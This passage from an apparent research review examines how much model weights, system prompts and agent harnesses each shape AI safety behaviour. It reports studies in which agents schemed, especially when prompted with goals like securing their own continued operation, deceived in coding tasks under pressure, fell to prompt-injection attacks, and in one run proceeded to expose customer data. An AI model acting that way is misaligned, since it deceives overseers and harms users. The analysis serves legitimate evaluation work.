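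When the interaction is large, the most useful causal statements are therefore about individual configurations. In the two-by-two example, switching from Model B to Model A makes plain chat 10 points safer and the office agent 14 points less safe, and an operator can act on both facts. The model's 0.8% share makes the choice of model look unimportant, though it matters a great deal in both configurations.

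### Questions to ask about a published share

- **Which models and configurations did the study include?** If it publishes the score for every cell, leave out one model or harness at a time and recalculate. A share that moves from 29% to 0.5% when one column goes is mainly a fact about that column.
- **What is the unit?** It may be a single response, an average per benchmark or an overall score. Two studies with different units can report very different shares for the same effect in points.
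- **What else counts toward the total?** Benchmarks, items and judges all enlarge the denominator, so adding a very hard benchmark can shrink every other factor's share.
- **How large is the effect in points?** Look for the average and for the worst single combination. For rare failures, compare the rates themselves, such as 1% and 2%.
- **How large is the interaction, and did the study repeat its runs?** Without repeats or some other estimate of chance, "interaction" may be mostly noise. If it is real and rivals the main effects, use the individual cells instead of the shares.
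- **Did every model run in every configuration?** If not, the study may have credited the weights with the work of a better harness.
- **Is the configuration you plan to use among those tested?** If it is, its own column is better evidence than any share. If it isn't, the share gives no assurance that the models will behave there as they did elsewhere.

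## Measuring the effect of system prompts

Operators can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so it is often the first part of a configuration they change. In experiments that test each model with each prompt, the prompt accounts for anywhere from under 1% to 93% of the variation in behavior. Most of that range comes from which prompts the researchers chose and what they measured.

### Which prompts to include

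A crossed test can use five kinds of prompt, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of prompt | Example for the bank's assistant | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| None | No system message | What the model does before an operator adds anything |
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant for bank customers" | Whether having a system prompt matters at all |
| Real | The bank's current prompt and those of similar companies | What the model does in actual products |
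| Paraphrase | The bank's prompt in three other wordings | How much depends on wording alone |
| Directional | "Verify identity first" and "Never keep a customer waiting" | How far an operator can move the behavior each way |

When an evaluation of a hosted model lists the system prompt as "none", it means only that the evaluator added nothing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who use a hosted model get a service that bundles the weights with default settings and system prompts.

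A neutral prompt controls for the presence of extra text. If it leaves scores unchanged, a change under the bank's own prompt probably comes from that prompt's content. Extra text alone often has little effect. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) found no significant change in accuracy for 10 of 11 models when about 200 tokens of neutral instructions were added to the user's message. However, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether assistants leave users in control of their own decisions, found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at asking clarifying questions, but that its score for this dropped after almost any addition to the request, even one asking it to act as a helpful assistant.

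Real prompts give a buyer the most relevant results, but each combines many instructions, so it is rarely obvious why two of them produce different results. Including them also helps evaluators avoid overstating the usual risk, which can happen when they test only artificial prompts. A post by Elstner on the Alignment Forum describes tests of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that its operator would not approve of. Without added text, only Gemini 3 Pro schemed, at a rate of 3% in one scenario. Phrases written to encourage goal-directedness raised that rate to 91%. Phrases taken from commercial agents mostly left the rates near zero, but one from the Comet browser raised Gemini's to 59%. Averaging over the commercial phrases could hide the Comet result.

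A test needs several paraphrases of each instruction, because a single wording can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of its phrasing. Paraphrases usually matter less than changes of meaning. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), 33 models answered political questions in the role of a voter, under several rewordings of the instruction. Their answers agreed with those under the original wording at a kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the instruction asked for an answer "as an LLM" instead, several models refused to take a position, so that version is better treated as a different instruction than as a paraphrase.

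### Obedience and disposition

The effects of directional prompts are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the bank adds "never change an address without verifying the customer's identity", and unverified changes fall from 10% to 1%. The bank now knows that the prompt works, but not how careful the model would be in situations the prompt doesn't mention.

In an analysis of variance, this improvement counts as an effect of the configuration because the prompt is what changed, even though the model's ability to follow the prompt comes from its weights. The improvement appears as a main effect of the prompt if every model in the grid follows the prompt equally well, and partly as an interaction between prompt and model if only some do. A large share of the variance can therefore be attributed to the prompt even when the weights matter a lot.

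Sturgeon and colleagues raise this problem in their own prompt test. Their benchmark scores six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. For the prompt test, they ran nine models from 2026 on 600 simulated requests, 100 per behavior, and used OpenAI's o3 as the judge.

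Each model ran under four conditions. The first had no system prompt, and the second had a neutral one that called the model a helpful, accurate and respectful assistant. The third had an "autonomy" prompt that told the model to support informed choices without taking control of important decisions, manipulating values or encouraging dependence. The fourth had a "direct" prompt that told it to carry out requests efficiently and avoid unnecessary caveats, delays and follow-up questions. The table gives the average scores, where 100 means the most support for the user's control.

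| Model | None | Neutral | Autonomy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 25.1 |
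| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 28.6 |

The neutral prompt changed each model's score by at most 3.9 points. Every model scored highest with the autonomy prompt and lowest with the direct one. The gap ranged from 6.5 points for Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini.

The two Claude models took the top two places in all four conditions, at least 21.4 points ahead of the rest, but their order changed. Sonnet led Opus by 5.8 points under the direct prompt and trailed it by 4.6 under the autonomy prompt. Models with middling scores also swapped places. Gemini led GLM-5.1 by 6.1 points under the autonomy prompt but trailed it by 4.1 under the direct one. With 600 requests per cell, a gap of a point or two could be due to chance.

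In a sum-of-squares calculation from the table, the model accounts for 89% of the variation, the prompt for 10% and their interaction for 1%. Without the two leading models, both Claude, the shares are 47%, 48% and 5%. The average gap between the autonomy and direct prompts is 13.7 points with the Claude models and 14.3 without them, so the prompt's share rises almost entirely because the remaining models differ less from one another.

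Sturgeon and colleagues caution that higher scores under the autonomy prompt partly reflect instruction-following, because that prompt names three of the six behaviors. Their results for individual behaviors support this. Scores under the two prompts differed by an average of 18.6 points for the three named behaviors and 8.8 points for the other three. The gap was only 2.8 points for correcting misinformation, which neither prompt mentions. It was 12.9 points for asking clarifying questions, but the direct prompt discourages follow-up questions.

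Naming a behavior in the system prompt doesn't guarantee an improvement. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8.3 points lower on avoiding value manipulation with the prompt that forbids such manipulation than with the direct prompt. This may be because the test rewards going along with a user's unusual preferences, which the direct prompt also encourages.

To learn about disposition, an evaluator should look at scores without a directional prompt, at behaviors the prompt doesn't mention, and at prompts that push against the desired behavior. An obedient model and a careful one can score equally well under a prompt that encourages care, but their scores should differ under one that discourages it. The direct prompt lowered Gemini's score by 8.7 points and Sonnet's by only 0.8. This is some evidence that Sonnet has a stable disposition, but the autonomy prompt also raised Sonnet's score less than Gemini's,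 so Sonnet may simply respond less to prompts of this kind.

### Why the shares differ so much

Haase and colleagues found that the share of variation due to prompts differed greatly between two measures of the same responses. They asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times with each of 10 prompts. Automated scoring measured how original the ideas were and how many each response contained. The prompts were task instructions with no system prompt, and the task was unrelated to safety, but the design separates all four sources of variation.

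| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt × model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Several of the prompts encouraged originality, for example by giving the model a creative persona or warning it against generic ideas. None targeted the number of ideas, which Haase and colleagues give as the reason for the 4%. The shares also depend on which prompts were tested. Four of the ten only reworded, reformatted, reordered or misspelled the basic instruction. Ten prompts like these would probably have produced a smaller share for originality, and ten creative personas might have produced a different share.

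The published 95% interval for the 36% estimate is 35.8% to 37.1%, but it was calculated by resampling the runs within each combination while keeping the ten prompts fixed. If the prompts were random draws from a normally distributed population, the interval for the prompt's variance component would run from about half the estimate to more than three times the estimate.

The political personas in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) had effects at the top of the range. The study used 12 system prompts of 70 to 250 words, which described ideologies in the second person ("You believe...") at three levels of intensity. Seven models answered 70 questions ten times under each of these prompts and a baseline prompt, giving 63,700 responses. The prompt accounts for 88% of the variation in economic position and 93% in social position.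 The model accounts for 2.5% and 0.7%, and the interaction between prompt and model for 8.4% and 5.1%.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's share is high partly because they designed the personas to span the ideological space. They contrast their result with a study by Sakhawat and colleagues, who kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that study, the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible because asking a model to play a hardline authoritarian is a far bigger change than rephrasing a question.

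They also argue that the design did not guarantee the model's low share, because a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. This is only partly convincing, because extreme personas enlarge the total, which shrinks the model's share even if the models differ as much as before. The average shift from baseline is better evidence. On scales from 0 to 100, it ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2, so every model moved a long way. However, the models had to choose one of five fixed answers, which may have exaggerated the shifts by ruling out qualified answers.

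A model's starting point limits how far a prompt can move it. Most of the models started left of center on economic issues, so they had less room to move left. The most extreme left-wing economic persona moved the models by 38 points on average and the right-wing one by 52, but they ended closer to the extreme under the left-wing persona. The larger shift to the right therefore doesn't show that models follow right-wing prompts more readily. Similarly, a prompt can't raise a safety score much if it is already close to 100%, so reports of a prompt's effect should include the model's baseline.

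### Refusing more or judging better

When a system prompt raises the refusal rate for harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, distinguishes these two effects. It assumes that each request has an apparent level of harm and that the model refuses any request above a threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance in apparent harm between the average harmful request and the average harmless one. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means more refusals.

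Both come from two rates, H for the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F for the share of harmless ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The invented figures below show why both rates are needed.

| | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ | c |
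|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original prompt | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Model A, cautious prompt | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Model B, original prompt | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

The cautious prompt nearly doubles refusals of harmless requests, while switching to Model B more than halves them. The two changes look equally good on a benchmark of harmful requests alone.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote system prompts for eight priorities: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, distrusting quoted text, offering safe help, and treating harmful text as material to analyze. Each priority had prompts at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72. For refusing, a vague prompt was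 "Be safety-first when responding", an explicit one listed what to refuse, and the clearest also covered uncertain cases. They also tested the models without a system prompt.

Ten openly published models answered 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under each system prompt. The refusal analysis of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every response three times without seeing the request or the system prompt, and a panel of judges settled disagreements.

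The prompts mainly changed the models' threshold for refusing, which the criterion measures. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts for answering and 0.30 with prompts for refusing, and it shifted in this direction in all 13 models. Clearer prompts also led to more refusals, with the criterion falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the clearest. Average discriminability hardly changed with clarity (2.36 against 2.41) and differed significantly between priorities by at most 0.21. It varied much more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08, or up to 3.02 among the ten with full data.

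A model with a d′ of 2.4 and the average criterion for prompts that encourage answering would refuse about 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. Changing to the average criterion for prompts that encourage refusing would raise these rates to about 82% and 7%. Keeping the prompts that encourage answering but switching to a model with a d′ of 3.0 would give about 83% and 2%. A bank can therefore use its prompt to choose which kind of error to reduce, but it will probably need a different model to reduce both.

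Gupta and Tanwisuth report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is a factor's sum of squares divided by the sum of that factor's and the residual's. It leaves out every other factor, so it isn't a share of the total variance, though readers can easily mistake it for one. Partial eta squared is 0.286 for the effect of the prompt's priority on the criterion. To get the variance share, we can recover each factor's sum of squares, in units of the residual mean square, by multiplying its published F value by its degrees of freedom.

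| Source of variation | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 91% | 91% |
| Priority of the prompt | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Residual | 8.5% | 5.6% |

The 0.286 thus corresponds to about 2% of the total variation. The paper's title is accurate, since prompts affect the criterion more than they affect discriminability, but the choice of model accounts for most of the variation in both. The residual includes any interaction between model and prompt. For discriminability, it is about ten times as large as the prompts' own contribution, so some prompts could improve some models' judgment and worsen others'.

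The shares would differ with other prompts. Each of the 72 prompts expresses one priority that a responsible operator might plausibly have, whereas real system prompts combine several. None tells the model to ignore harm. The scores for the three commercial models are imprecise because their samples are small, but the main pattern holds among the other ten models.

The automated judge is a more serious weakness. One person labeled 105 responses from the commercial models and agreed with the judge on 72. They agreed on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help, meaning responses that withhold the harmful part and offer an alternative. The judge labeled six of those 27 as refusals. If some prompts produce more of these mixed responses than others, part of the apparent change in the threshold could come from the labeling.

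The prompts also affected how often models did something other than refuse or answer. Prompts for clarification raised the share of responses that asked for more information from 32% to 47%, and prompts for safe help raised the share that offered it from 2.8% to 6.8%. The signal-detection analysis counts both kinds of response as failures to refuse, so a prompt that makes the bank's assistant ask a suspicious customer a sensible question can lower the assistant's measured discriminability.

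### Deception and scheming

There is much less evidence on deception. Several experiments test more than one model under more than one prompt, but none of those below measures how much of the variation in deception comes from the model and how much from the system prompt.

Kumar's study is large, with 67,221 scored records from 11 models. He set out to study scheming under threats of shutdown, but his main finding concerns instructions to always answer. The tasks tested whether models would decline unanswerable questions, ask about ambiguous ones and find errors in draft solutions. In one condition, Kumar added a harmless system message and ended each task with an instruction such as not to refuse or claim insufficient information. Eight of the 11 models lost between 5.5 and 26.9 percentage points of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.4%, almost level with the leader, to 57.5%, the lowest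 score of all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.2 points. Across the 11 models' scores with and without the added text, the text accounts for 44% of the variation, the model for 36% and the interaction between them for 20%.

Much of this loss occurred because models followed the instruction to pick an answer, and the scoring marked them wrong for picking one when the question had none. The result is still useful to operators because, as Kumar notes, customer service prompts often contain similar instructions. But giving a wrong answer when told to pick one isn't deception. The judge for scheming flagged fewer than 2.5% of the responses it could assess, and it examined only conditions without the instruction to answer, so the study can't show whether that instruction affects scheming. The instruction was also in the task rather than the system prompt, where a model might weigh it differently.

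*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measures deception in software development tasks. Across seven models, the rate of active deception was 50% with neutral prompts, 56% with prompts that offered a reward and 68% with prompts that applied pressure, although the direction of the change varied between models. The language of the prompt had little effect on the overall rate, but Qwen3.7-Max's rate was 13 percentage points higher in English, and Kimi K2.6's was 5 points higher in Chinese.

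The largest effects come from prompts that supply a goal. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *SchemeArena* that giving agents an explicit long-term goal, such as securing their own continued operation, raised scheming from roughly a quarter of runs to about three quarters. They tested older models and kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, so neither rate is an estimate of how often models scheme in ordinary use. Obedience complicates this result too, because an agent that pursues a goal from its prompt is partly doing what it was told.

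In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied the broadest set of models, testing 23 in 11 simulated environments. They switched 12 features of the situation, including several instructions, on or off at random in more than 600,000 runs. This let them estimate the average effect of each feature without running every combination. Giving the model an explicit goal raised the odds of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of about 1.5. Telling it to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of, or to consult humans when uncertain, also had a relatively large effect.

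*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes about half of the explained change in behavior to features that should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to its continued operation, and half to other features. The researchers acknowledge that testing other features might have given a different split. The split also compares parts of the situation with one another, so it doesn't measure how much the weights contribute.

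The effect of a phrase may depend on the rest of the system prompt. In *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, phrases that encourage long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in different prompts. An operator who wants to know what a new sentence will do should test it inside the complete system prompt.

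## Measuring the effect of the agent harness

Replacing a harness changes more of a system than rewriting its system prompt does, because each harness has its own prompt, tools, memory and rules for stopping. In crossed experiments from 2026, the harness accounted for between under 1% and 88% of the variation in scores. The share depended mostly on which models and harnesses the researchers compared, and partly on whether the tasks included an attack.

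### How a harness can change safety

A harness affects safety partly through the text it gives the model. The bank's harness, for example, determines whether the model can distinguish a customer's own words from the contents of a document she uploaded. The harness may also drop the instruction to verify her identity when it condenses a long conversation.

Besides limiting which actions are possible, a harness can hold an action until a person approves it. There is little evidence on how much this helps, because benchmarks usually need agents that run unattended. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran Claude Code without permission checks and OpenAI's Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox. *HarnessSafe* used similarly permissive settings. Both benchmarks therefore measured failure rates with human approval switched off.

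Finally, a harness can have a second call review the first. In the two-agent harness that Gringras tested, the same model reads its answer under a different prompt, checks it for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements, and may then revise it once. This raised the score on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6% and the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 percentage points, but losses on the bias benchmark outweighed these gains. The overall effect ranged from a gain of 3.8 points for Llama 4 to a loss of 3.9 for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2, so an operator can't assume that adding a reviewer will make a system safer.

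### Safety in ordinary tasks

Koc and colleagues also graded their 53,100 runs for safety. The tasks are errands such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges. For most tasks, a judge checks the result against a list of criteria, about half of which concern safety. For example, the agent must not reveal a private note or recommend paying an invoice twice.

Across all runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. The rate ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average rates for each harness differed much less, from 14.5% in Codex to 17.5% in Claude Code.

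Eleven models ran in every harness, giving 55 pairings of model and harness. Across these pairings, the model accounts for 75.5% of the variation in failure rates and the harness for 4.7%. Recalculating the shares from the published rates gives the same result. As with the pass rates, the remaining 19.8% combines chance with the interaction between model and harness. Each rate is an average over 900 runs, so chance can account for at most about 4 of those 19.8 points.

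Most of the rest comes from runs that left no files. In four pairings of model and harness, 10% to 19% of runs failed every criterion of their task, which Koc and colleagues count as leaving no files. For example, Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 26.0% of its runs in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its runs left no files, compared with 10% to 13% in the other four harnesses. Without the runs that left no files, all five harness averages lie between 14.3% and 14.7%. A rough recalculation that removes these runs, treating each as a safety failure, attributes 93% to the model, less than 1% to the harness and 7% to the remainder, most of which could be chance.

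Whether to exclude these runs depends on the question being studied. An assistant that produces nothing wastes the customer's time but doesn't leak her data. An operator would still want to know that one pairing produces nothing in almost a fifth of its runs. The rule also selects runs by their outcome, so it may exclude some that did leave files and were bad in every respect.

The harnesses changed how the models worked. In Claude Code, models called tools 59% more often and read 61% more text from files, compared with their own averages across harnesses. This extra activity made almost no difference to safety among runs that left files.

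We can't tell from the study how effort affects safety, because the safety rates pool all three effort levels. Going from the lowest to the highest effort raised the pass rates of 11 of the 12 models, by up to 19.1 points, and lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's by 4.1 points. Pooling could hide a harness effect that appears only at high effort. Gemini's results in Pi, a minimal open-source harness, may be an example. Its pass rate fell from 61.3% at low effort to 46.0% at high effort, and 13.7% of its runs there left no files.

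Some of the safety criteria partly measure completeness. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion that answers fail most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it. The judge may also be too strict. When people regraded a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures.

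Six of the authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the tested harnesses, and the OpenClaw Foundation employs or hosts two of them. The results don't particularly favor OpenClaw, which has the third-lowest rate of safety failures and the highest average cost per run. The judge is a more direct concern, because all the work was graded by GPT-6.1 Sol running in Pi, and both that model and that harness were among those tested.

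Gringras also tested ordinary questions without an attacker, but one of his harnesses had a much larger effect. Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate by 7.3 points, partly because it drops answer options, while ReAct and the two-agent harness each lowered it by 0.8. Both smaller effects fall within the 2-point margin he had set before collecting data for treating two configurations as equivalent. Of the three harnesses, only map-reduce splits up the question. General-purpose assistants such as Codex and OpenClaw normally give the model the whole request, which may be why Koc and colleagues found such small differences.

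On sycophancy, even map-reduce had almost no average effect (+0.4 points), because the changes for Claude Opus 4.6 (−16.8) and Llama 4 (+18.8) nearly cancelled out.

### Safety under attack

*HarnessRisk* measures how often an attacker succeeds while an agent works on a harmless request. For the four models that ran in all three harnesses, the table gives the attack success rate as a percentage of runs, where lower is safer.

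| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 65.4 | 37.3 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Average | 55.2 | 42.4 | 33.0 | 43.5 |

GLM-5.2's rate is more than four times as high in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, enough to change which model looks safest. The harness averages differ by 22 points, compared with 3 in the everyday tasks. Even so, the model accounts for more of the variation than the harness does, 66.0% against 18.5% in a sum-of-squares calculation from the table. Judging by the spread across repeated runs, chance accounts for less than one point of the remaining 15.5%, so nearly all of it comes from the interaction between model and harness.

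A lower rate can also mean that the agent did less. This hardly applies to GLM-5.2, which completed the user's task in 92.9% of runs in Nanobot and 95.3% in OpenClaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed it in only 80.0% of runs in Nanobot, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw, so some of its apparent safety in Nanobot may come from not finishing the task.

The researchers suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present the source of a piece of text and who authorized it, but they acknowledge that reading individual runs can't establish the cause. They also found that noticing a risk often didn't prevent an attack. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw explicitly identified a risk in 97.9% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 31.2%. When a model notices a risk but acts anyway, a harness could prevent harm by blocking the action or asking for approval.

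*HarnessSafe* scores how early a system stops an attack, on a scale where 100 is best. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the score ranged from 39.4 in Claude Code to 62.3 in Codex. With Claude Code as the harness, it ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 across models. Here, too, changing the model had a larger effect than changing the harness, but the two effects were of the same order of magnitude.

Feng and colleagues tested 51 pairings of 11 models with five harnesses on 212 risky software tasks. Code in each test environment checks whether harm occurred, so the results don't depend on a judge model. Each risky task also has a harmless version, and a task counts toward a pairing's safety score only if the pairing completed the harmless version in all four attempts. This prevents a model from looking safe because it can't do the task. A task counts as compromised if harm occurred in any of four runs,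 so the reported rates are higher than the chance of harm in a single run. If every run had an independent 30% chance of harm, 76% of tasks would count as compromised.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.4% (OpenCode) | 97.7% (mini-SWE-agent) | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.0% (OpenCode) | 92.4% (mini-SWE-agent) | 11.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) | 7.1 |
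| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (mini-SWE-agent) | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) | 14.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) | 48.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. When they compared individual tasks, they found that the same task more often led to harm in one harness but not in another if the model was stronger. The overall harm rates support this conclusion less strongly. Across harnesses, the rates for the two models they class as weak, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, vary by 8.3 and 11.4 points, while the median variation for the nine stronger models is 8.7 points.

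The weak models' compromise rates are also so close to 100% that they can't vary much between harnesses. Measured in odds, the harness has a large effect on Qwen3.5-4B, whose odds of a compromise are five times as high in its worst harness as in its best. For Claude Opus 4.8, they are only 1.5 times as high. The set of tasks changes too, because Qwen3.5-4B passed between 52% and 68% of the twins, depending on the harness. The claim still holds in practice, because no harness in the study makes Qwen3.5-4B safe, while changing the harness can help a stronger model a good deal.

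GLM-5.3 is the clearest example. It passed 96.2% of the twins in both mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so a difference in competence can't explain the 48.6-point gap. Feng and colleagues point to Codex's system prompt, which tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. In one run, Kimi K3 recognized that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the harness's instructions to work autonomously and went ahead. It stopped in another run with the same instructions.

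This explanation is probably incomplete. Pi and mini-SWE-agent both lack such instructions, yet GLM-5.3's rate is 45.5% in Pi, well above its rate in mini-SWE-agent. And Qwen3.8-Max does better in Codex (24.3%) than in Claude Code. A direct test would be to delete the instructions from Codex and rerun the same tasks.

### The dispute over task performance

A similar dispute concerns how well agents complete their tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that, on long tasks and among leading models of comparable ability, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. The paper calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

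Its theoretical argument treats the harness as the controller of a feedback loop. The model's only input is what the harness puts in its context, including any record of earlier steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines how soon evidence of a mistake reaches the model and whether the model can undo it. The argument explains how a harness can affect behavior but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The effects of the model and the harness are also harder to separate than the argument implies, because the model influences how much context the harness has to manage. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found that leading models used fewer tokens than weaker ones at every level of difficulty.

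The experiment tested three models with each of three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal harness passes the whole history and unprocessed error messages to the model. The improved one condenses the history, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full one also checks each step and can return to an earlier state. The table cells show the percentage of tasks solved.

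| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance across harnesses for a given model averages 18.5 squared points, and the variance across models for a given harness averages 2.4. The reported 7.8 is the ratio of the first to the second.

*MedicalHarness* proves that both averages include the interaction. With N cells,

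average harness variance = (SS_harness + SS_interaction) / N

average model variance = (SS_model + SS_interaction) / N

In this grid, the sums of squares are 150.1 for the harness, 5.1 for the model and 16.3 for the interaction between them. About three quarters of the "model variance" is therefore interaction, and the harness's sum of squares is about 30 times the model's. The models' average scores are within 2 points of one another, as expected, because the researchers chose models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6).

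*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reached the opposite conclusion after testing eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the estimated model effects span 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the harness effects span 0.087, a ratio of 5.2. But the models range from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between them were almost guaranteed. The study also ran each developer's harness only with that developer's models, so it can't show how Claude Code, for instance, would affect a GPT model.

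The two ratios also use different measures. One compares variances, which are in squared units, and the other compares ranges. Squaring the range ratio of 5.2 to make it comparable gives about 27, so the studies' results differ even more than their headline figures suggest.

### Why the studies disagree

Narrowing Koc and colleagues' data from eleven models to the best five lowered the model's share of the variation in pass rates from 95.7% to 65.6%. If we keep only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose average pass rates are within 1.1 points of one another, the model accounts for 1.7% of the variation and the harness for 55.4%. Most of the rest comes from the interaction between model and harness, because Claude Code lowers the pass rates of the two OpenAI models by 7 to 8 points but not those of Anthropic's Fable. Choosing closely matched models is enough to turn a result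 like Harbor-Index's into one like the Binding Constraint Thesis's.

The table compares the main results. The shares for pass rates across all eleven models and for everyday safety are published figures, and the others are calculated from published scores. The Feng and colleagues row covers the seven models that ran in all five harnesses.

| Study | Outcome | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
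|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | Everyday safety | 11 × 5 | 75.5% | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Gringras | Safety benchmarks | 5 × 4 | 53.4% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| *HarnessRisk* | Attack success | 4 × 3 | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | Harm in coding tasks | 7 × 5 | 92.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Koc and colleagues | Tasks passed | 11 × 5 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Koc and colleagues | Tasks passed, three best models | 3 × 5 | 1.7% | 55.4% | 43.0% |
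| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Tasks solved | 3 × 3 | 2.9% | 87.6% | 9.5% |

The thesis is limited to comparable models, so results from models of very different strength don't refute it. But much of the support for the thesis comes from this restriction, because models with similar scores have less room to differ. The paper also acknowledges that the leaderboard scores used to find comparable models themselves depend on a harness.

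Models with similar ability can differ in safety. Among the same three leading models, the model accounts for 68% of the variation in safety failures and the harness for 17%, some of which could be chance. Fable fails a safety criterion in 12.2% of runs, compared with 9.4% for Astra and 9.7% for Sol. A buyer choosing among equally capable models may therefore find that the choice of harness affects task completion more than the choice of model does, but that the model still has the larger effect on safety.

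The measured effect also depends on which harnesses are compared. The thesis was tested with harnesses built to differ in quality, whereas Liu and Han compared three shipped products on tasks from the same coding benchmark. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness did show effects, such as OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

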